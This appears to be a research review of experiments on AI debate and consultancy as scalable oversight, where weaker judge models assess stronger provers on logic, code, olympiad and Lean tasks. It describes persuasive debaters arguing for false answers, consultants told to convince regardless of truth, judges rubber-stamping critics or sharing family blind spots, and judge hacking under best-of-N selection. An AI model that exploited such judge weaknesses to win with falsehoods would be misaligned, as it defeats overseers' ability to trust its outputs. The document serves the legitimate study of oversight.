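The judges often could not follow a correct objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that is the closest of the other tasks to a short proof. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Such a judge needs to get better at following correct objections, and a stronger critic would not help it much.

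Other variations support the same conclusion. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, even though the second and third rounds contained all the direct criticism. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also suggest that weighing a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly, and that some training in judging might remove this disadvantage.

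### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, where the model defends its own answer, and open debate. In an open debate, one debater defends the model's own answer and the other must oppose it, even if it is right. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the consultancies and debates in which the model had defended the answer it gave.

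On the closed tasks, the model's own answer was right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. They agreed less often after an open debate, which made them somewhat less accurate when the model was right but much better at rejecting its wrong answers.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. With 84 right answers for every 16 wrong ones, a loss of one percentage point on the right answers cancels a gain of 5.25 points on the wrong ones. This helps explain why the strongest judge was about equally accurate overall in the two formats, while the weaker judges did worse with open debate. As the model improves, debate has to catch a larger share of its remaining errors to keep overall accuracy from falling.

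When verdicts are used for training, however, rewarding a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the lower acceptance of wrong answers to be open debate's most important advantage, though they did not train any models to test this.

### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Training that rewards debaters for winning will make them more persuasive. For debate to work as a training method, judges should then become more accurate, or at least no less accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this on QuALITY by running a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models, and giving each an Elo rating, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but greater persuasiveness in consultants made the judge less accurate.

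Kenton and colleagues repeated this with five debaters, rating them on single-round debates. On the closed tasks, debaters did better when they had the right answer, as the theory requires. But this advantage did not clearly grow or shrink with the debaters' persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy varied little from one debater to another.

An exploratory study by Arjun Panickssery, which used only GSM8K, gave a similar result. The project later grew into the work in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025). Panickssery generated wrong answers to 100 problems, each with a supporting proof, and paired them with the right answers. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in single-round debates and as consultants. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

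Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. With 100 problems, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results suggest that the non-mathematical sets were not the only reason for the mixed result on the closed tasks.

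The judges also seemed to favour debaters that resembled them. As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with the debater running the same model, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last among the debaters, but neither Llama judge did. Kenton and colleagues saw a hint of the same preference, since their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest.

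This preference could help explain why persuasiveness and accuracy did not rise together. If a debater wins partly because it writes like the judge, its rating measures resemblance as well as skill, and resemblance does not help the judge find the right answer. The preference also matters for training, because a developer might well choose a smaller model from the debater's own family as the judge. The debater could then win by exploiting shared habits of style or reasoning.

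### Comparing the rewards for truth and falsehood

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between debate and consultancy is flawed because a judge's accuracy depends on who chooses the consultant's side. They illustrate this with a method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be equally accurate without providing any oversight.

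Consultancy has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when the consultant argues for it and 0.4 when the consultant argues for the wrong answer. If a coin flip decides the consultant's side, the judge's average probability for the right answer is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. If the consultant chooses and is right 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, even though the judge is just as gullible.

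Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an agent would earn by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the agent has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In the example, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, regardless of how the consultant's side is chosen. For OpenTrust, it is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because arguing for the wrong answer succeeds as often as arguing for the right one.

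Like Youden's J, the measure gives no credit to a judge that accepts every claim. This issue came up again in the later dispute over macro-F1.

If two copies of a model debate and speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as the agent. Then p(false) is 1 − p(true), so the measure depends only on how strongly the judge believes the right answer. A debate that leaves the judge at 0.6 has a difference of log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41. It would tie with the coin-toss consultancy above on average probability, but it does better on the new measure because it rewards lying less.

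Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 GSM8K problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the wrong solutions, with instructions to prefer misunderstandings of the problem to arithmetic errors. A calculator can't settle a dispute over a misunderstanding, since the arithmetic can still be correct, as in 48 − 12 − 24 = 12. The researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values.

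| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

On this scale, a judge scores 2 if it always gives the right answer a probability of 100%, and 0 if it always gives it 50%. The figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% on its own and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. Debate therefore improved on the judge alone by much less than it improved on consultancy, although the result is more favourable to debate than Panickssery's earlier one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and mainly a demonstration of the measure.

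Consultancy's very low score is surprising, because a single argument without questions did about as well as no argument. The researchers conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But some of the gap could come from the instructions, which also differed between the two methods. The consultants were told to answer questions with the sole aim of convincing the judge, and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The other agents were told to argue as well as they could and to look for an interpretation that would make their answer right.

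In this experiment, more persuasive debaters also gave truth a larger advantage, contrary to the earlier GSM8K result. This is partly because the researchers measured persuasiveness by the score an agent could expect if it usually argued for whichever answer would score higher. In a debate between two copies of a model, raising the judge's probability for the right answer from 0.7 to 0.9 increases both this expected score and the advantage of truth. The trend is therefore weaker evidence than Khan and colleagues' tournament, where the ratings came from wins against other debaters.

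The agent score difference also depends on a model that can argue convincingly for a falsehood when told to. If the model lies badly, every method will appear to reward honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average, because a method can favour truth on most questions and still reward a dangerous lie on a few.

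## Olympiad problems: when a critic helps a weaker judge

In the spring of 2026, Elasky and colleagues moved the test from word problems to olympiad problems, which strong models still get wrong often enough to test whether a judge can catch their errors. They also let the critic agree with the prover. In mathematics, judges scored higher with debate than with consultancy for all three pairs of models, but only one of the three judges scored higher after a debate than after reading the solution without any arguments.

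This modest result still improved on the team's earlier work. In the February trial by Elasky and Nakasako, debates with a single prover lost to consultancy in five of eight comparisons and won one. The win came on the grid puzzles, when debaters used the best of four speeches.

### The protocol

1. The prover writes a solution and states a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons about it and declares that it agrees or disagrees. Both debaters can see its reasons from then on.
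3. The two write simultaneous rebuttals for one or more rounds.
4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

The instructions included some basic coaching, such as to solve the problem independently before looking at the prover's answer. When a round had two speeches, the judge always read the critic's second, which could favour the critic slightly.

The design follows the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, except that the critic chooses whether to oppose the prover, as Kenton suggested. In the original debates, the second debater had to oppose the first. In open consultancy, the prover defends an answer it believes, so the fairest comparison adds a critic that also argues for what it believes.

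Each judge gave verdicts in four formats. In full debate, it read the solution, the critique and the rebuttals. A shorter version of debate stopped after the critic's first speech. In full consultancy, the prover wrote further speeches defending its solution without opposition. In the judge-alone baseline with a proposed solution, the judge read only the solution.

In each of the three pairs of models, the larger model played both prover and critic, and the smaller one was the judge. The pairs were Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, and Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, where the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

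### Finding problems with reliable answers

The mathematics results combine three sets of problems with short final answers. IMO-AnswerBench, described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), contains 400 problems from past olympiads, which experts altered so that models could not rely on memory. OlymMATH-Hard, from *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) by Sun, Min and colleagues, has 100 difficult problems in English. The team assembled the third set, Uncontaminated Math Olympiad 2026, from contests held in the preceding few months.

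Elasky and colleagues needed several attempts to find suitable problems. Machine-generated labels saying whether a solution was right were often wrong, so they repaired the labels for IMO-AnswerBench and gave up on Omni-MATH, a much larger olympiad collection. In a separate audit of Omni-MATH, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) produced *Omni-MATH-2*, editing 647 problems, or 14.6% of the set, and tagging 247 as non-standard because, for example, they asked for a proof or had no reference answer. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), argues that faulty evaluation methods, as well as faulty data, make benchmarks less useful.

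Label errors do the most damage when the prover is nearly always right. Suppose it solves 95 problems in 100 and the answer key is wrong on 3% of them. About three correct solutions are then labelled "wrong", along with the five that really are. More than a third of the solutions labelled "wrong" are therefore right, and half of the macro-F1 score depends on how the judge handles this group of about eight. Older benchmarks often have this problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the benchmarks it re-examined, mislabelled or badly posed questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. Elasky and colleagues rejected several coding and logic sets because their models already scored as high as the labels allowed.

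Bad labels can also count against debate in particular. In the February coding trial, a critic could truthfully say that a program would fail a test, and the prover could reply, also truthfully, that the program met the specification and the test was broken. The team later traced the judges' high rate of false acceptances in that trial to faulty tests like these.

Even with good labels, a prover can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For this reason, the first version of Elasky and colleagues' post called mathematics with final-answer scoring "a near miss" as a testbed. In pilot debates, models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. The team collected the 2026 problems to test whether the models had memorised the answers, but the same thing happened on the new problems, most obviously with Qwen. They concluded at the time that debate could not supervise final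 answers in mathematics, because refuting the reasoning did not refute the answer, but they still added the mathematics results in the June update.

Two of the pilot debates show how a critic can fail. One problem concerned handing out sweets to 25 students. The prover decided which case was worst, added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300, which was wrong. The critic said that the derivation was sound and the arithmetic verified, but did not test the prover's reading of the problem. In the other debate, the prover had to find the largest value of a ratio and assumed that the best sequence falls in equal steps. The whole solution depended on this assumption, but the critic accepted it and went on to check the arithmetic. The final number was correct, so the critic's agreement counted as a success in the scoring.

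### Debate against consultancy and against the bare solution

The table gives the judges' macro-F1 on mathematics.

| Prover and critic / judge | Problems | Solution only | Solution and first critique | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
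| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Full debate beats full consultancy in every row, by 0.155, 0.064 and 0.034. But consultancy is also worse than the bare solution in every row, so much of debate's lead comes from the prover's extra speeches lowering the judge's score. For the larger Qwen pair, these speeches lowered the score by 0.106, so debate's gain over the solution alone is 0.049. For gpt-oss, they lowered it by 0.068, slightly more than debate's 0.064 lead. The Qwen3-4B judge scored 0.050 lower after a full debate than after reading the solution alone.

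The one positive result against the bare solution, a gain of 0.049, is also uncertain. On the coding tasks, the 95% interval for a comparable gain with the same models extended about 0.04 to either side. The mathematics test had fewer problems, so the gain there is close to what chance could produce.

Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that full consultancy produced false agreement much more often than the other formats did. A solution to a mathematical problem already contains the argument for its answer, so further speeches by the prover may add little except confidence. On ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of coloured-grid puzzles, the Gemini judge improved from 0.719 to 0.766 when the prover explained its answer. The answer there was a grid, and the judge learned from the explanation which rule the prover had used.

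The team also published how much accuracy changed from consultancy to debate, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects.

| Prover and critic / judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
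| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

The intervals for the smallest judge include zero, so its advantage over consultancy could be due to chance. The other two judges' gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all their experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that debate made judges reject more wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. If that holds exactly for the larger Qwen pair, a gain of 6.3 points in balanced accuracy means the judge caught 12.6 more of every 100 wrong solutions. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points because about a fifth of the solutions were wrong. On the same assumption, the gpt-oss judge would have caught 11.6 more of every 100 wrong solutions. Its accuracy rose twice as much as the Qwen judge's because its prover was wrong more often.

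### The dispute over macro-F1

The team published the accuracy figures because Julian Michael asked for them. He objected that macro-F1 favours evenly split verdicts, and gave the example of two judges who guess at random when half the solutions are right. One accepts half of them and the other accepts 90%. Neither can tell right from wrong, but he gave their F1 scores as 0.5 and 0.18. The second figure is roughly the F1 score for the wrong solutions alone. Averaged over both classes, the scores are 0.50 and 0.40, so the gap is smaller but still misleading.

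Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy would make consultancy look better than it was, because their provers were usually right. But they conceded that part of a macro-F1 gain could come from the balance of verdicts, and they checked for this in two ways.

First, they calculated what judges would score if they decided at random but accepted solutions as often as the real judges. On the coding tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debates and 86.4% after consultancies. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in acceptance rates therefore accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.14 gap between debate and consultancy scores.

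They then recomputed the comparisons with Youden's J. Debate's advantage remained significant in the five cases where they had reported one, including the two larger pairs on mathematics. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the balanced-accuracy column above gives the same information.

Michael's concern about the choice of score was still useful. For the larger Qwen pair, the reported macro-F1 rises from 0.535 to 0.690, but the changes in accuracy and balanced accuracy would raise it only to about 0.64, or 0.66 under the most favourable assumptions. The macro-F1 and accuracy calculations probably used somewhat different sets of verdicts or averaged them differently. Balanced accuracy is the safer guide to how much debate improved on consultancy for this pair. These checks don't cover the comparison with the bare solution, where the case for debate is weakest.

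### Why the rebuttals made so little difference

In mathematics, stopping after the first critique scored higher than full debate for both Qwen pairs and slightly lower for gpt-oss. On coding and logic tasks, the judges that benefited from debate gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. This agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 when they shortened their debates.

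The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, was easier to persuade. Of its 988 verdicts on the coding tasks, rebuttals changed 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no gain in macro-F1. In mathematics, rebuttals lowered its score from 0.625 to 0.575. The prover writes half of the rebuttals, so they may affect a weak judge in the same way as a consultant's speeches.

A developer who only needs a verdict can therefore skip the rebuttals. For the larger Qwen pair on code, this cut the number of tokens per problem from about 60,000 to 31,000.

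The result fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute, as in the prime-counting example. But an olympiad solution is short enough for a critic to point directly to the bad step, which the judge can then examine. Few disputes in these experiments would need a second round, so the experiments do not test whether a long exchange can narrow a hard dispute. The models also had no training in debate, and Elasky and colleagues point out that later speeches might become more useful if training rewarded debaters for using them well.

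### A critic that classifies better than the judge

The team explains the mixed results by proposing two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and being better at solving problems is not enough. On the coding tasks, the critic Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of problems and its judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 52%, yet debate did not help. Qwen3.5-122B had a smaller lead over its judge, 74% against 65%, and debate helped a good deal.

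Models are also generally better at checking answers than at producing them. On coding and logic tasks, the debaters solved 60–74% of problems and judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. This gap appeared both in the pairs that succeeded and in those that failed. The two groups differed in how much better the critic was than the judge at checking, since a judge may be good at checking too.

The next table compares them by macro-F1 on the tasks where the team studied this most closely. The critic's score is calculated from how often it agreed with right and wrong solutions.

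| Prover and critic / judge | Task | Critic's own verdict | Judge, solution only | Judge, with first critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

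In the first three rows, the critic is well ahead of the judge, and the judge's score rises to about the critic's level. In the last two, the critic helps little or not at all. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a further test also suggests that a critic helps less when the judge is closer to it in ability. In the coding debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers replaced the 35B judge with another copy of the 122B model. The judge's score on the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score after a full debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033.

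The judge's instructions can have a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the prover's defence and construct its own check. The team expected this to help, but removing these instructions raised the 35B judge's score on the bare solution from 0.661 to 0.746 on code. With the longer prompt, the judge had sometimes invented counterexamples to correct programs. Removing the instructions also reduced debate's lead over consultancy to 0.073, which was still significant. The gain from rewording the prompt matters for mathematics because it is larger than the 0.049 the same judge gained there from debate over the bare solution. For gpt-oss, however, the simpler prompt made results worse.

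Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic has an advantage over the judge before relying on debate. A developer would take a small sample of solutions whose correctness is known, compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's, and read some debates to see how the judge uses the critique. This is practical for mathematics but much harder for the open-ended work that debate is meant to supervise, where known answers are scarce and a sample of easier questions might be misleading.

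### Checking the critique or copying it

The second condition is that the judge must treat the critique as a claim to check. One coding debate shows how this should work. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The prover's program rejected requests only when s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The judge rederived this and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would have accepted this request, even though it is impossible because the smallest total for three nodes is 5. Without the critic, the same judge had retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program.

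In another debate, a gpt-oss critic correctly noted that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and then rejected the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99.

To estimate how common each behaviour was, the team had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and mark whether the judge had checked anything itself. The figures below are for correct verdicts on the coding tasks.

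| Judge | Formats without a critic | Formats with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate did not help two of the judges on code, and those two checked much less after a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise the arguments instead, and when they did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes. No person verified Claude's labels, so the sharp drops in checking are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

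One result in the June update fits this account poorly. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's recall, the share of solutions it classified correctly, separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

A judge that simply copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. A judge that ignored the critic would score about the same in both, though somewhat lower in the second because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. The real judges fall in between. The team concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior judgement, and that the judges are "likely just rubber stamping" it despite instructions to check. The figures show that the judges depend strongly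 on the critic, but not how much of the drop comes from harder problems. Measuring that would require the judges' verdicts on the same solutions without a critique.

Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that appeared to check nearly everything, had the largest drop. A model can write out a long derivation and still arrive at the conclusion the critic suggested, so a transcript full of checking is weak evidence that the verdict was independent. This leaves the first condition better supported than the second. If judges mostly adopt the critic's opinion, the critic's lead alone predicts the gain. The developer could then use the critic's verdict directly, but developers need a judge because nobody yet knows whether the stronger model can be trusted.

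Judges can also fail by paying too little attention, as the gpt-oss judge did when it dismissed the input 0. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured a related failure on the 4,181 problems of the cleaned Omni-MATH set. They had copies of gpt-oss-120B solve the problems together, without a weaker judge. In one arrangement, a planner, a solver and a reviewer divided the work. In the other, three equal agents discussed a shared answer and submitted it only after all three approved.

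When the specialised reviewer flagged an error, it was right more often than the group, with a precision of 0.861 against 0.644. But when its criticism was useful, the solver changed its answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the group discussion. The group solved 89.2% of the problems and the specialised team 85.2%. Ordering the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered its accuracy, while placing the criticism in the text it was working from helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues caution that the two arrangements differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The results do show that a good critic is of limited use if the model receiving its criticism does not act on it, and that telling that model to respond may not fix this.

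### Models from the same family

In every pair, the judge came from the same family as the critic, and the critic was a copy of the prover. A commenter on the post noted that a judge might follow an argument more easily if a related model wrote it, but that related models may also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

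The critics' mistakes give some support to that suspicion. On code and logic, they were more likely to approve a wrong solution than to object to a right one, for every pair. Qwen3.5-122B missed about 27% of its own faulty programs when it acted as critic. When the critic approves a wrong solution, the judge sees two strong models agree on it. In most of these cases, the critic had adopted the prover's setup of the problem and checked the work within it, as in the debate about the sweets. A critic from another model family might set up the problem differently, but its objections could also be harder for the judge to follow.

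### Whether a critic that may agree is an adversary

Michael also objected that this is not adversarial debate. He thought it sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a grader with extra steps built around it. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael was interested in oversight as a source of feedback that gives a system the right incentives. On that view, experiments should include a debater who tries to win with a false claim, because training might produce such a debater.

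Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debaters have partly shared interests. They hope to train models both in this form of debate and in one where each side gains exactly what the other loses.

A critic's verdict is evidence only if the critic is free to agree, in which case a judge can do well by copying it. If the critic must always object and four solutions in five are right, a judge that copied it would reject every solution and be wrong 80% of the time. To do better, the judge would have to tell sound objections from empty ones. The judges did poorly when the critic was wrong, which suggests that many of them would struggle with this, although those critics were honestly mistaken and weren't rewarded for persuading anyone.

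For labelling solutions with current models, there is a good case for letting the critic agree, since a critic that always had to object would spend most of its time attacking correct work. Training may be different, because neither debater in this experiment was rewarded or penalized for any verdict.

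## Lean proofs: a cheap stand-in for training debaters

To learn how debaters behave when they have an incentive to win, researchers have to reward them for winning. Training a model this way is expensive, and a poor result may come from the training settings instead of the debate rules. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper substitute tried at the research group Arcadia Alignment. The researchers had models write many solutions and speeches for each problem, then used a calculation to favour the ones that did best with the judge. This technique, best-of-N sampling, imitates the pressure of training without changing the model.

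One of the three kinds of task was writing proofs in Lean. The metric was how often the solution selected for the prover was correct, not how often the judge was right. A judge that is wrong about many solutions can still be useful here if it tends to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

### Lean and miniF2F

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. An author states a theorem in Lean's notation and usually proves it with a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of what remains to be proved, and each tactic changes that list. The tactics also build a detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. As Lean's reference manual explains, a bug in a tactic therefore can't make the kernel accept a bad proof. The earlier false proof about divisibility by 12 would fail in Lean at its second step, which needs a proof that 12 is prime.

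The problems came from miniF2F, a collection of 488 theorem statements that Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, drew from school competitions, the International Mathematical Olympiad and coursework. One of them says that if a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. A model proved it in one line of Lean:

`nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]`

The tactic `nlinarith` searches for a proof of an inequality, and the brackets contain three facts to help it. The last one, that (a − b)² is never negative, already implies the result. Without such hints, the tactic fails. A judge can therefore fully understand the mathematics and still not know whether Lean will accept the proof.

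The main weakness of the olympiad experiments was that a prover could be marked correct despite faulty reasoning. Scoring with Lean avoids this because Lean accepts a proof only if every step holds. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof may still prove the wrong thing, because the formal statement may not match the intended problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the Lean and English versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F. These discrepancies matter little for the debates, since everyone worked from the Lean version.

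Most of the collection is now easy for specialised systems. In 2021, the best model that Zheng and colleagues tested proved 29.2% of the test problems within eight attempts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that four recent systems all solve the same 83.2% of the 244 test problems, and that only 22 are too hard for all four. Gould and colleagues used general-purpose models and selected problems that were hard for those models.

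### From many speeches to one solution

The full version of the experiment has four steps.

1. The prover writes 50 solutions to a problem. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the prover writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge reads each solution with one critique and one rebuttal, and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the total probability it gives to "yes" and "no".
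3. The calculation works backwards. For each critique it favours the rebuttals with the highest scores, for each solution it favours the critiques that leave the lowest scores, and finally it favours the solutions that hold up best.
4. Lean checks which solutions are correct, and the researchers calculate the probability that the selected solution is one of them.

In best-of-n selection, the prover draws n solutions from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool has N solutions and one of them ranks r-th from the bottom, the probability of selecting it is

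(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution beats the given one, and the second is the chance that every drawn solution is worse. With a pool of 50, best-of-10 selects the top solution 18% of the time. Gould and colleagues could therefore vary the selection pressure on each side separately without generating anything new. Best-of-1 means no selection, so an unoptimised critic's effect on a solution is the average effect of all the critiques of that solution.

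The 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues also selected persuasive speeches but, unlike this calculation, did not test them against the other side's replies.

### A tree small enough to work by hand

Suppose the prover has written two Lean proofs. Proof A is correct, and proof B uses a lemma that does not exist. Each proof has two critiques and no rebuttals. The scores are invented and represent the judge's probability that the proof is correct.

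| | No critique | Vague critique | Specific critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Proof B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With a pool of two proofs, best-of-2 selects the higher-scoring one with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. Without a critic, B scores higher, so the prover's accuracy falls from 50% with no selection to 25%. Its average score rises from 0.75 to 0.775, and this combination of higher scores and lower accuracy indicates judge hacking.

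With an unoptimised critic, A's score is (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55 and B's is (0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.40. The prover now selects A three times in four, and its accuracy is 75%.

A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three times in four. A's score becomes 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.525, and B's becomes 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.25. The gap between the proofs almost doubles, but A was already ahead, so accuracy stays at 75%. Optimising the critic improves accuracy only when it changes which proof scores higher. If B's scores had been 0.95 and 0.20, its average of 0.575 would have beaten A's 0.55, and the best-of-2 critic would have put A ahead by lowering B's score to about 0.39.

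### Models, problems and cost

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played prover and critic, and the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. Gould and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b as judges. The instructions forbade the critic to concede that a solution was correct, although critics in the olympiad experiments could do so. The prover could not concede either, and it could not rewrite its solution in the rebuttal.

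The researchers used 28 questions, ten of them programming problems from LiveCodeBench and the other 18 divided between miniF2F and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. They kept questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% but at most 60%). Each question took about 52,500 debater calls and cost roughly $500, plus $3 for the judging, so running one pair of debaters on the full set costs about $14,000. Every extra round of debate multiplies the number of calls.

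To save money, the debaters worked without hidden reasoning. A critic therefore often raised several supposed flaws and realized while writing that they were not flaws before it found a real one, by which point the judge had reason to distrust it. The judge answered in a single word because that gives a finely graded score. A judge that reasons first has to be sampled repeatedly, and many solutions would then tie. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers tried a reasoning judge, sampled eight times. The prover without a critic did better, but little else changed.

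### Lean behaved differently

When only the judge evaluated the prover's solutions, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. On ARC-AGI, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge doesn't always lower accuracy. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both LiveCodeBench and Lean, where the judge's scores fell and accuracy rose.

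The rebuttal round raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. On Lean, it made the prover more convincing, raising its scores by more than on the other tasks, but the selected proofs were correct less often. The gains on code and puzzles differ from the results of Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals seldom improved a verdict.

A plausible reason is that a judge can check less of a Lean debate. If a critic says a program fails on a certain input, the prover can trace the program on that input, and the judge can follow the trace. In a grid puzzle, both sides can point to particular cells. Disputes about Lean proofs are often over whether a lemma exists under a certain name, or whether a tactic will finish the proof. The prover can assert either with confidence, and a judge that can't run Lean can rely only on its memory. Gould and colleagues did not test this explanation.

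To test whether debate helped merely by adding text, they also let the prover think before answering, for up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but worse on Lean. Critiques and rebuttals can only help choose among proofs the prover has already written, while thinking can produce better proofs.

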